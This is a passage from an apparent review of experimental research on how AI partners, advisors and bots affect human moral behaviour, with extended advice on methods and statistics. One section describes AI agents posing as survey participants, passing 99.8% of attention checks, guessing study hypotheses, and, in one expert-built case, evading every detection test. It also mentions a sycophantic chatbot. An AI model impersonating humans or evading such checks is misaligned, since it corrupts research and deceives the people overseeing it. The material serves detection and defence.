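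In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) made the labels much more visible. They analysed 2,234 participants from 776 groups of three. In each of ten rounds, the players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost value as time passed. Any two players could settle the division and leave the third with nothing.

All the players were people, but each saw the others labelled as human or AI and did not know their own label. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by those with the human label. The gap did not clearly change over the ten rounds.

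Exclusion explained only part of the gap, and the researchers attributed 71% of it to worse terms for AI-labelled players who were included. Players with the AI label were part of 83.5% of final agreements, against 88.2% for the others. When players with the human label faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". Players with the AI label received less even when all three players agreed.

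Half the groups read that an AI player acted independently, and half that a person might have delegated decisions to it. The payoff gap was £0.160 in the first case and £0.148 in the second. The data could not quite rule out a small effect of the description, but mentioning a possible delegation did not clearly protect the person the AI supposedly represented.

This seems to conflict with von Schenk and colleagues' finding that people share more when a person receives the machine's earnings. However, the recipient in a dictator game cannot refuse the gift, whereas a bargainer has to guess what the other side will accept. People may offer an AI player less because they care less about it, or only because they expect it to settle for less. Bargaining experiments therefore measure well how much the AI label lowers offers, but not how much of that reduction comes from people's ethics.

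### Why the label matters in some games

The table compares the four experiments.

| Experiment | What participants saw of the partner's behaviour | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, pairs | Its choice after every round | About 10 points less cooperation |
| Karpus and colleagues, second player in the trust game | Its choice before their own | 41 points less cooperation |
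| Mutzner and colleagues, groups of four | Only the group's total | Less than 5 tokens out of 100, by the researchers' test |
| Godazgar and colleagues, groups of three | Each player's proposals, next to a label | 18% lower earnings |

One likely explanation is that participants who see what each partner does can reward or punish that partner. In the public goods game, the AI player's contribution was combined with the others' into a total, so nobody could tell whether the AI player or a person had contributed little. People also could not withhold money from the AI player alone.

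The payoffs support the same conclusion. Mutzner and colleagues multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it four ways, so each token contributed gave every player 0.375 tokens. The contributor had a net loss of 0.625 tokens, the other two people gained 0.75 between them, and the bot gained 0.375. Even a contributor who thought the bot's share was worthless could therefore give other people more than she lost, whereas in a pair with a machine she would have nobody else to help.

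In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) studied people who assumed their partners were machines. According to Mutzner and colleagues' summary, people cooperated less with such partners, and the gap closed only when players could both reward and punish one another.

These explanations come from comparing studies that also differed in their games, participants and instructions. A direct test would use the same public goods game throughout and randomly vary whether players see individual contributions or only the total, and whether a person receives the AI player's earnings.

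### Watching a machine choose

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) came close to testing a machine role model in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, an experiment with 165 people in Russia. They adapted Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which actors give the same wrong answer before the real participant speaks.

Participants judged 18 moral dilemmas related to the trolley problem. In 12 of them, they first heard an answer that went against the majority view of what was right. One group heard it from six actors on a video call. A second group heard it from a recorded robotic voice presented as an AI system, and a third heard the same voice add a sentence or two of moral reasoning. A control group answered alone.

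The researchers measured how far participants' answers were from the scripted ones, so a lower score means more conformity. The average score was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI system that gave reasons and 1.56 with the one that did not. The difference between the two AI systems was significant (p = 0.001), but the difference between the human majority and the AI system that gave reasons was not (p = 0.60).

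The two may still differ in influence. A rough calculation from the published test statistic does not rule out a difference of about 0.3 in favour of the human majority, nearly as large as the effect of adding reasons. The paper also describes the score ambiguously. It states that the reference answers came from the control group, but the researchers wrote the script to contradict that group. The results point in the reported direction only if the researchers reversed those answers.

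Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI system that gave reasons and 0.8% for the one that did not. People apparently went along with the actors in public but kept their own view, whereas any influence the AI system had was more likely to reflect a real change of mind. Researchers who study role models therefore need a private measure, or they may mistake politeness toward other people for a change of mind.

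Other differences confound the comparison between human and AI influence. The human influence came from six people and the AI influence from one system, and only the AI system gave reasons, which also made it resemble an advisor. The main limitation is that the choices were hypothetical. No participant watched a machine break a rule for gain and then had the chance to do the same.

### Awards from bots on Reddit

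Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) studied machine influence outside the laboratory in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. They ran accounts on the discussion site Reddit that looked like either a person or a bot, and gave users a symbolic award worth a dollar. A short message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. Including a control group that received nothing, the experiment had nine conditions and 2,442 observations.

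The awards mostly had no detectable effect on what users did over the next 12 hours. Recipients did not post more, and praise for their integrity did not lead them to use more moral language. They were more likely to reply privately when the sender appeared to be a person rather than a bot, which suggests that at least some noticed who sent the award.

Lottery awards from a bot seemed to backfire. Recipients then posted less (p = 0.027), wrote fewer words (p = 0.009) and used a less positive tone (p = 0.037). After moral praise from an apparent person, recipients' later posts received more votes (p = 0.048). The researchers had planned to correct for the number of tests but reported uncorrected results.

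The correction matters because nine outcomes and eight kinds of award allow 72 comparisons with the control group. If the awards had no effect, about 5% of these, or three to four, would be significant by chance, and the paper reports four. This count is rough because the outcomes are related, but it gives little reason to believe that any of the four effects is real.

The field experiment avoided the artificial setting of a laboratory game, and users did not know they were being studied. This meant that they had not consented, which the researchers acknowledge as an ethical problem. The outcomes are also poor measures of ethical conduct, since posting more often does not make someone more honest or generous. A more direct test of a bot as a role model would record whether users who receive an award, or see a bot give one, then give awards to others.

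### Treating people differently after working with a machine

Contact with a machine could also change how people later treat one another. Studies of this spillover avoid the problem of how to handle a machine's payoff, because a person receives the money in the second stage.

In *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality*, Pisch, Undorf and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 158 people to solve a complex language task with either a human or a language model assistant. Participants then played dictator games and took tests of implicit attitudes. Women who had worked with the assistant were less prosocial afterwards than women who had worked with a human, and the effect appeared only among women. The researchers' analysis suggested that these women had lost trust in the assistant's goodwill.

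A result that appears in only one subgroup needs replication, partly because the groups are small. If half the participants were women, each condition included about 40 of them. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect only if the effect is about 0.6 standard deviations or larger. Smaller effects are more likely to be missed, and estimates of them that reach significance tend to be exaggerated.

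Testing each subgroup also adds another chance of a false positive. If working with a language model has no effect on anyone, testing men and women separately gives about a 10% chance of at least one significant result, compared with 5% for a single test. Testing ten independent subgroups raises the chance to about 40%.

Finally, a significant effect in women and a non-significant one in men do not show that the effect differs between the sexes. If generosity fell by 10 points among women and 5 among men, each with a standard error of 4, only the drop among women would be significant. But the 5-point difference would have a standard error of about 5.7 and could easily be due to chance. A replication should register the prediction about women in advance, recruit enough people to test the difference directly, and report the result for the whole sample.

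In another test of spillover, Mutzner and colleagues had participants make one choice in a prisoner's dilemma with a member of their former group after the public goods game. Cooperation did not depend significantly on whether the group had included an AI-labelled player. But that player had been one of four and its actions were hidden, so the test is weak evidence about the effects of hours of close work with a chatbot.

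### Breaking a rule together

None of these experiments had a person and a machine break a rule together, although that is what the partner role meant in the 2021 account of how machines might corrupt people. A participant who takes points from an AI player acts against the machine, whereas in joint cheating both partners gain and someone else loses. Researchers have therefore hardly tested whether people cheat more or less with a machine than with another person.

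The die-roll task for pairs, in which both players earn money only if their reports match, could test whether people cheat partly to help a partner. A machine could report first, and the participant would then roll a die in private and decide whether to report the same number. The researcher would compare how participants respond to machine and human partners who make identical reports, and would vary whether a person receives the machine's earnings. If helping a partner is part of the motive, participants should cheat less when no person receives those earnings.

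A machine partner that reports one six after another would also set an example. To separate the effect of that example from the effect of having a machine partner, another group could watch the same reports and then roll only for themselves, with no shared payment. This group would also provide the missing test of whether people copy a machine's dishonesty when their own money is at stake.

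## Recruiting participants, informing them and recording the AI system

An experiment on joint cheating, or on any other role a machine can play, fails if participants do not believe what researchers tell them about their partner, or if many of the supposed people in the sample are AI systems. Even a sound result is hard to repeat if the researchers did not record which model they used.

### Why economists forbid deception and psychologists allow it

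Experimental economists almost never lie to participants, and the journal *Experimental Economics* does not consider studies that involve deception. Uri Gneezy, an economist who wants to relax this rule, reviews the arguments for it in *Experimental methods* (2026).

One argument, in its strict form, is that lying to participants is morally wrong even if they gain from it. A narrower form is that a researcher who promises a payment must make it.

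Another argument is that lying weakens the researcher's control over the experiment. An incentivised task works only if people believe their choices change real payments. Someone in a dictator game who suspects there is no recipient has no reason to share, so researchers learn nothing about that person's generosity when he or she keeps the money.

Gneezy considers the harm to other researchers the strongest argument against deceiving participants, because people who discover one lie may doubt the next researcher's truthful instructions. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter tested this in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008) by deceiving some participants, telling them so, and inviting everyone to a later study. Deceived participants were less likely to return, and many of those who returned behaved differently. Gneezy also cites a review by Ortmann and Hertwig, who agreed that being deceived makes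 people suspicious but found little evidence that a laboratory's reputation for deception makes others suspicious too.

Psychologists' ethical codes allow deception when a study is important and the researchers see no honest way to do it. The researchers explain the deception to participants afterwards, in a debriefing. Some classic designs, such as conformity experiments with actors, depend on deception.

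The two disciplines differ less in practice than in their rules. Economists generally accept withholding information, such as the hypothesis, and in some studies of discrimination, researchers send people to apply for jobs they do not want. Gneezy proposes weighing the drawbacks and benefits of each deception, especially online, where he thinks some of the old justifications have weakened.

Research on AI gives economists another reason to keep their rule against deceiving participants. Many laboratories recruit from the same few online platforms, so a participant who learns that the "human advisor" in one study was a chatbot has good reason to doubt the advisor in the next, even if that advisor is human.

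### What real AI output adds

A researcher can write advice and label it as the work of an AI system. This tests how people react to the label, but it cannot measure how the content of real AI advice affects them, because the text is only the researcher's guess at what an AI system would write.

Researchers can truthfully label text as AI output if an AI system actually generated it. Such text also includes features that a researcher might not think to invent, such as GPT-J's advice about a second die that did not exist.

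Researchers can still shape real output by choosing among many drafts, so they should report how many texts the model produced and how they selected the ones they used. Even with real output, researchers must deceive participants if the design requires false labels, as it did in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

Researchers sometimes need a participant's partner to behave in a fixed way. Gneezy describes how Eckel and Wilson achieved this honestly. They told participants that they would play against both real and simulated opponents, and paid them only for the games against real ones. The die-roll experiment with GPT-J used a similar idea in its "50% chance" wording.

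### Measuring what participants believe

Participants may not believe what researchers tell them, even when it is true. In the donation study by Maier and colleagues, only 64% of the people with a human advisor believed that the advisor was human, and only 60% of the advisors thought they were talking to a person.

Such doubt can hide a source effect. Suppose everyone believes the AI label, a share b believes the human label, and the doubters behave as if they were dealing with an AI system. Then

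measured source effect = b × effect among people who believe the label.

If b is 0.64, an effect of £5 appears as £3.20. Detecting the smaller effect with the same reliability takes about 2.4 times as many participants (1/0.64²). A study may therefore find no source effect because too few participants believed the label, even if the label affects those who do believe it.

Researchers should ask about belief after the main decision, so that the question does not make participants suspicious. A scale from "certainly a person" to "certainly an AI system" is more informative than a yes-or-no question, because mild doubt and firm disbelief may have different effects.

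Participants who believe a deception may differ from those who don't, so analysing only the first group can bias the results. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) reports an experiment that presented a chatbot as a human, such as a journalist, and excluded participants who realised it was not human. The researchers acknowledge that the remaining participants may have been the people most easily influenced.

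The main analysis should therefore keep all participants in their randomly assigned groups, with the believers analysed separately as a check. When Maier and colleagues ran this check, the only change was that three of the ratings participants gave, including how much the advice had changed their minds, no longer differed significantly between human and AI advisors.

### How language models enter a sample

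A participant who doubts that an online partner is human may be right, even when the researcher has been honest. The partner may be a person who pastes in replies from a chatbot. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, use "LLM pollution" for the involvement of large language models in online tasks meant to measure human responses. They distinguish three forms:

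- Partial mediation: a person takes part but uses a model for some of the work, such as translating the instructions or writing an answer.
- Full delegation: an AI agent completes the whole study in a web browser, with little or no human involvement.
- Spillover: people change their behaviour because they expect AI to be present, or because using it has changed their habits, even if no model is involved in the study.

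In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Many of the answers looked machine-written, though copying is not proof of AI use. One answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". The researchers also cite a study of online workers in which up to 24% used a language model after being asked not to.

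Partial mediation is a particular problem for research on advice. Reporting a die roll takes one number, but writing advice is just the kind of task people hand to a chatbot. Suppose a share q of the "human" texts came from a model and affect readers exactly as the AI texts do. Then

measured gap between human and AI advice = (1 − q) × true gap.

If AI actually wrote a quarter of the texts labelled as human, a true gap of $2.00 between human and AI advice will appear as $1.50. This biases a study towards finding that the two have the same effect, as several of the best-known experiments did.

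Participants who delegate the whole study to an AI agent can distort a baseline of decisions. ChatGPT-5.5 gave away the full £97 every time Maier and colleagues presented it with their study's donation decision directly, while participants without advice gave an average of £30.4. If one in ten of these participants had been an agent that answered the same way, the average would have risen by about £6.7, more than the £4.6 difference between the no-advice group and the people who chatted with the model. The calculation is illustrative, and nothing suggests that this happened. Maier and colleagues screened participants with a bot-detection task before they could continue.

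Agents might distort some groups more than others, because a model may respond to a treatment differently from a person. In a private die-roll task, an agent has no die to roll, so it may invent the number it reports. The researcher would then count that number as evidence about human honesty.

### How common AI participants are

Researchers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, to remove careless participants, on the assumption that careful, coherent answers come from people. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials.

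Westwood's agent could also identify a study's purpose. In an experiment on support for military strikes, it did so in 85% of runs in one treatment and 96% in the other. An agent that identifies the hypothesis may produce answers that confirm it, and the hypothesis of an experiment comparing AI and human advice is easy to guess.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood's result shows what an agent can do, not how often agents take part in studies. Completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over many studies. One of the five researchers works for the recruitment platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound.

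In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests flagged many of the agents and almost none of the people. The researchers then used these five on seven survey platforms.

| Source of participants | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
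|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The in-person group is essential for interpreting the other rows because it shows how often real people fail the tests. Several tests that the researchers discarded were so hard that more than 16% of real people failed them. The failure rate on Prolific did not differ significantly from the in-person rate. If 2.4% of real people fail, four or five of the 12 Prolific participants who failed were probably human, so a researcher who excludes everyone who fails will lose some genuine participants.

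A study funded by Prolific gives lower figures. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study found probable machine-written text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Both studies suggest that the choice of platform matters a great deal.

Neither the 6% nor the 45% is the rate of AI use on Prolific. Zhang and colleagues used tests designed to catch agents, which may miss people who ask a chatbot for help, and people can copy and paste without using AI. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample reported using AI to answer open questions. Partial help therefore seems much more common there than full delegation.

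Zhang and colleagues also asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Removing the flagged responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average from 2.33 to 1.22, which no longer differed significantly from the in-person average. Some flagged participants may use AI and sincerely approve of it. Even so, this minority, if undetected, would have more than doubled the apparent difference between the Mechanical Turk and in-person groups' moral views.

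### Safeguards and their limits

Rilla and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, because each has a weakness.

| Safeguard | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Asking participants to confirm that the answers will be their own | Reduces AI use without ending it, and may make people suspect that others are using AI |
| Blocking pasted text or showing instructions as images | Models can read screenshots, and people can retype an answer |
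| Bot-detection services | A person can step in to pass the check for an agent |
| Hidden instructions that only software reads | Newer agents may recognise and ignore them |
| Recording typing and mouse movements | Agents may learn to imitate people |
| Supervised sessions, by video or in a laboratory | Higher cost and less privacy |

An earlier version of their paper, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), shows that different checks can flag mostly different participants. After the pilot, the team added several safeguards to its main study. A hidden instruction caught 16 participants, or 1.6%, but only two of them also had a suspicious score from a bot-detection service. Another 4.7% tried to copy or paste. Still, a few participants who had passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers.

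Detection also depends on keeping the tests secret. Zhang and colleagues invited experts to build agents that would escape their tests. Agents built by experts who did not know the tests were caught every time. One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Better or cheaper models could make such agents worth running, so researchers need to vary their tests and keep checking them against people they have met in person.

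Where possible, researchers should run these checks before assigning treatments, so that exclusions cannot make the groups less comparable. The case for supervised sessions is strongest for studies that need human advice or live human partners, because one advisor who should have been excluded can affect everyone who reads their advice.

### Recording the AI system

The name "ChatGPT" has covered many models, each of which can have several dated versions, so the name alone does not identify a model. The same version may also behave differently on a website and through a programming interface, because the website may add a hidden system prompt or information from earlier conversations.

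In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026), Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues set out what a study should report. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts judges proposals over several rounds. Sixty-eight experts rated 29 possible items in the first round, and 80 voted on a revised list in the second. The checklist, called GUIDE-LLM, consists of the 14 items that won more than two-thirds of the votes.

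| Area | What researchers report |
|---|---|
| Scope | What the model was used for, and how far people supervised it |
| Model | Provider, size, exact version and date of access; how they reached it; settings; customisation; memory between sessions |
| Prompts | The exact prompts and any system-wide instructions |
| Data | How they handled personal or sensitive information |
| Validation | How people checked the output, and any filtering or conversion afterwards |
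| Reproducibility | The code that called the model |
| Competing interests | Funding, free access to models and ties to companies |

When a model also analyses the results, its output needs to be validated. Maier and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to classify their conversations and had a research assistant independently classify 10% of them. They dropped five measures on which the model and the assistant did not agree well enough. A study like this needs separate records of the model that talked to participants and the model that classified the conversations.

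Conversation transcripts did not get enough votes to be required, so they are only an optional item. That is reasonable for many uses of a model, but in a live-advice experiment the transcript is the only record of what each participant read. Even a complete prompt shows only what the researcher asked the model to do, which may differ from what the model did. Researchers should keep every message with its time, the treatment, and any reply that failed or that a filter blocked.

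Even a complete record may not allow an exact replication. Most commercial models run on the company's computers, and the company can change or withdraw a model without notice or explanation. If a later study then gets a different result, researchers cannot tell whether the participants or the model caused the difference. A model's answers can also vary under the same settings, even when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. Some newer models do not let users set the temperature.

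Experiments with fixed texts are least affected when a model is withdrawn. Another team can show new participants the saved GPT-J advice even if GPT-J no longer runs. An experiment with live conversations needs a working model, because new participants will write new messages. An open-weight model, which researchers can download and store, avoids the risk of withdrawal, but it may not be the system most people use. One compromise is to test a hosted model and add an open-weight model as another treatment.

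Researchers can also send the hosted model the same test messages on each day of the study and save the replies. A sudden shift in the replies would reveal an unannounced change to the model. Running all the treatments at the same time prevents such a change from affecting only one of them. If the model later becomes unavailable, another team can send the same messages to its replacement and see how far the new replies differ from the saved ones.

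### What researchers owe participants

These experiments give people advice to cheat or arguments meant to change their moral views. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that chatbots that talk to participants require particular attention to safety, oversight and informed consent. However, their item on ethical implications, which also covers debriefing, is optional. The experts left out approval by an ethics committee because they considered it standard practice in any study.

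Informed consent requires that participants know before they start that they may talk to an AI system, that it may give bad advice, and who will read what they write. Researchers can still withhold the hypothesis. Participants should also be free to leave a conversation that upsets them.

Researchers who invite people to report a die roll for money must pay for the number reported, even if they can see that the number is false. They should also keep any record of lying separate from participants' names, because agreeing to take part in a study does not mean agreeing to a public record of dishonesty.

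If participants were advised to cheat, the debriefing should explain that the researchers assigned the advice and do not endorse it. If a chatbot tried to persuade them on a moral question, the debriefing should state which side it was told to take and give the arguments for the other side. When a study includes a follow-up, as Teng and colleagues' did after two weeks, debriefing participants before it would spoil the measurement. But waiting leaves them under a possible influence for longer, so a delay is easier to justify for minor wrongs than for decisions about someone's health or family.

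Debriefing participants may not undo the AI system's effect on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues similarly found that a warning did not measurably weaken a sycophantic chatbot's influence. Researchers can check whether the debriefing worked by asking the moral question again afterwards.

Conversations about real conflicts also affect people who never agreed to take part. If a chatbot persuades a participant not to apologise to a friend, the friendship may suffer, so researchers should debrief participants before they have time to act on the advice. The transcripts may also describe the friend in detail. Feuerriegel and colleagues recommend sharing example interactions with sensitive information removed. For private conflicts, removing names may not be enough, and giving other researchers supervised access to the transcripts is safer than publishing them.

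## Deciding what a result shows

Several of the best-known experiments on AI and ethical conduct found no statistically significant difference between the influence of AI and that of people (a null result). Leib and colleagues found none between the effects of AI and human advice to lie. Maier and colleagues found none between the donations people made after talking to ChatGPT-5.5 and after talking to a person. Such results do not establish that AI and people have the same influence. To judge that, a reader needs to know how large a difference the experiment could have missed, and whether its texts, models and human advisors are typical.

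### Why "not significant" does not mean "the same"

A significance test starts from the assumption that two treatments have the same effect. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption and the others behind the analysis are correct. A small p-value is evidence that the effects differ. A large p-value is not evidence that they are the same, because a study with few participants will often produce one even when the treatments differ.

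An equivalence test can support the claim that a difference is negligible. Researchers set bounds at the smallest difference that would matter in either direction, then test whether the data rule out differences that large. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the bounds in advance. In the usual version, the difference counts as negligible if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

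*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) describes a school district that would pay for a reading app only if it raised scores by at least 0.2 standard deviations. The gain is 0.30 in a trial with 100 pupils per group and 0.03 in a trial with 10,000 per group. Both results have a p-value of 0.034. The small trial leaves open whether the gain reaches the district's threshold, while the large trial shows a gain that is probably real but too small to pay for.

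*Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) distinguishes equivalence tests, which assess the absence of a meaningful effect, from Bayes factors, which assess the absence of any effect. A Bayes factor compares the hypothesis of exactly no difference with a rival hypothesis, so its value depends on how large an effect the rival predicts.

Maier and colleagues used a common default for the alternative hypothesis, which gives a 50% probability to effects larger than 0.71 standard deviations. In their experiment that is roughly £17, or more than half the average donation without advice. Few people would expect a four-minute chat to change donations that much. An alternative hypothesis that predicted smaller effects would have fit the data better, so the evidence for no difference would have been weaker than the published factor of 5.21.

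The same data would pass an equivalence test only if the test allowed a wide margin. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 90% confidence interval of −£7 to +£2 for the difference between AI and human advice (AI minus human). Someone who thinks a £5 difference matters therefore cannot call the two kinds of advice equivalent, even though the Bayes factor favours no difference.

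### How precise the matched advice experiment was

In the die-roll experiment with matched AI and human advice, each group had about 200 people, and their reports had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The standard error of a difference between two groups, which measures how far chance typically moves it, was therefore about

1.5 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.15.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, which here is 0.3 points. The published interval for the gap in reports between human and AI advice to lie was −0.29 to 0.28. AI advice to lie raised reports by 0.61 points, so the data rule out a gap much larger than half that effect, but not a gap of a third of it.

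The corresponding 90% interval is about −0.24 to 0.23. An equivalence test would find the two sources equivalent with bounds of 0.3 points but not with bounds of 0.15. A reader who chooses the bounds after seeing the result can get either answer, so researchers should fix them beforehand. The pass at 0.3 also involved some luck, because the estimated gap was almost exactly zero. Even if the sources had identical effects, an experiment of this size would have only about a one-in-three chance of passing with those bounds.

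The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the interval takes about four times as many people, or 800 per group. An 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with bounds of 0.15 points would take about 1,700 per group. Combining the groups that knew the source with those that did not narrows the interval to about 0.2 points either way without adding participants, but it measures the average gap across both conditions.

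Leib and colleagues also tested whether switching from honest to dishonest advice changes reports more when a person wrote the advice, which is called an interaction. This calculation uses four groups instead of two, so the standard error rises to 0.21. With AI advice, the switch raised reports by 0.59 points. The estimated interaction was 0.07, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.49. The effect of switching with human advice could therefore be anywhere from less than half to nearly twice as large as with AI advice.

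Leib and colleagues report in their appendix a Bayes factor of more than two million in favour of a model in which only the type of advice matters. The rival model added six terms for the source, the disclosure and all their combinations. Six separate pieces of evidence at about 11 to 1 each would multiply to the same figure. Against the other rival models, the factor was at least ten, which is still good evidence but much weaker.

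### Texts and models as samples

The calculations so far treat every reader as an independent case. But each group in the experiment read only 20 different texts, so about ten people read each one. If one text was unusually persuasive, its readers would all tend to report higher numbers, and the group would contain less information than its size suggests.

The design effect measures this loss. If m people read each text, and r is the share of the variation in reports that comes from differences between texts, then

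design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

With m = 10 and r = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. The 200 readers then provide as much information as 200/1.45, or about 138, independent readers. The true r for the advice texts is unknown. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a range of 0.00 to 0.20 for most comparable correlations, such as those between students in one seminar group. At 0.20, the 200 readers would be equivalent to about 71 independent readers, and the 95% interval would extend almost 0.5 points either way.

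Recruiting more people helps much less if they all read the same texts. The table assumes that r is 0.05.

| Texts per group | Readers per group | Equivalent independent readers | 95% margin of error for the AI–human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 138 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 800 | 271 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 800 | 552 | 0.18 |

With only 20 texts, the margin could never fall below about 0.21, however many people read them. Researchers who ignore this problem can also find differences that don't exist. With enough readers, even a trivial difference between two particular sets of texts becomes statistically significant, and *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that the rate of false positives can approach 100%. The usual remedy is a statistical model that treats the texts, like the participants, as a sample from a larger population. *Fixing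 the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that many researchers generalise from a handful of materials, although most would distrust a comparison of five people with five others.

The problem is smaller when the same texts appear under two labels, as in the trolley experiments, because a persuasive text then influences people under both labels. But those experiments used very few texts. The finding that ChatGPT's recommendation influences people as much without reasons as with them comes from one answer for each side of the dilemma.

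An experiment that uses one model samples only one AI system. Thousands of GPT-J texts in the die-roll experiment would have given a better picture of GPT-J, but not of AI in general. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 with people who earned money for persuading others, and found that the results depended on the model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that findings about a model often fail to carry over to a differently worded prompt. Researchers can test several models and prompts, but they should report the results for each separately.

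### Which people the AI is compared with

The choice of human baseline can change a result as much as the choice of model. Hackenburg and colleagues showed this by comparing AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations about UK policies. The table shows how far each group moved people's views on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Base pay per hour | Preparation | Change in views |
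|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | About eight more hours, using a coaching tool | 9.7 points |

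The AI systems moved views by about 13 points, 8.2 more than random workers but only 4.6 more than elite debaters. A study that used only random workers for comparison would have reported an advantage nearly twice as large as one that used only elite debaters.

The researchers also limited some AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, about 50 words every 92 seconds. The difference between these systems and the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). This null result is much more informative than the one in the die-roll experiment, because the interval is narrow compared with the effect of either persuader.

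Which comparison is fair depends on its purpose. A charity that wants to replace its fundraisers with a chatbot needs to know how the unrestricted chatbot compares with professionals. A psychologist who asks whether people respond differently to a machine's arguments has good reason to equalise length and speed, just as Leib and colleagues equalised the quality of the advice. The Reddit replies in the sycophancy research suit neither purpose well, because the people who wrote them were not giving private advice.

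All these human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to persuaders the audience knows and trusts. This is a serious gap for moral advice, because people may ask a chatbot instead of a friend.

### How researchers score conduct

Scoring treatments differently can make conduct appear to differ between them. This may have happened with the delegation dial, where only one of seven positions counted as honest. Even when the same scoring rule applies to everyone, researchers must choose which outcome to compare. In the die-roll experiment, average reports were almost identical after AI and human advice to lie, but more people reported a six after human advice. The published regression results are consistent with the odds of reporting a six being anywhere from 12% lower to twice as high after human advice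 as after AI advice. The evidence that AI and human advice had the same effect is therefore stronger for average reports than for reports of a six.

When the outcome is a text, such as an apology or a chat, someone has to classify it, and researchers increasingly give this job to a language model. They check its work against a human coder's with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

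kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a person judges that the advisor challenged the user in 3% of conversations, while the model never finds a challenge. They agree on 97% of conversations, but only because the model always answers "no", so kappa is zero. Maier and colleagues kept only measures on which the model's kappa with a human coder was at least 0.60. They checked this on about 30 conversations, which is enough for common features of a chat but not for rare ones. When the model classified all the conversations again, kappa between its two attempts was 0.79 to 0.91. The model was therefore consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes both times.

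Coding errors that are equally frequent in both treatments make the difference between them look smaller. If a model misclassifies 10% of conversations in each direction, a true gap of 40 percentage points appears as 32. But errors that are more frequent in one treatment can create a gap where none exists. A model might detect praise more easily in another model's full sentences than in a person's clipped replies. Researchers should report agreement separately for AI and human conversations.

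Human raters can also be wrong. In the delegation experiments, they saw many more requests to cheat than the people who wrote the instructions reported making. High agreement with the raters would not have shown whether the raters or the writers were right.

### Subgroups and plans made in advance

Testing many individuals carries the same risk of chance findings as testing many subgroups. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual people were. Taken alone, three were significantly higher than the estimate for AI, but about 16 such results would be expected by chance if everyone were exactly as persuasive as AI. A report on only those three could have presented them as people who outperformed AI. Correcting for the number of tests reduces such false positives.

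Preregistration lets readers see which tests the researchers planned. It also guards against ending data collection as soon as the results look good. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, researchers who checked their data 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05 found a nonexistent effect in 38% of studies.

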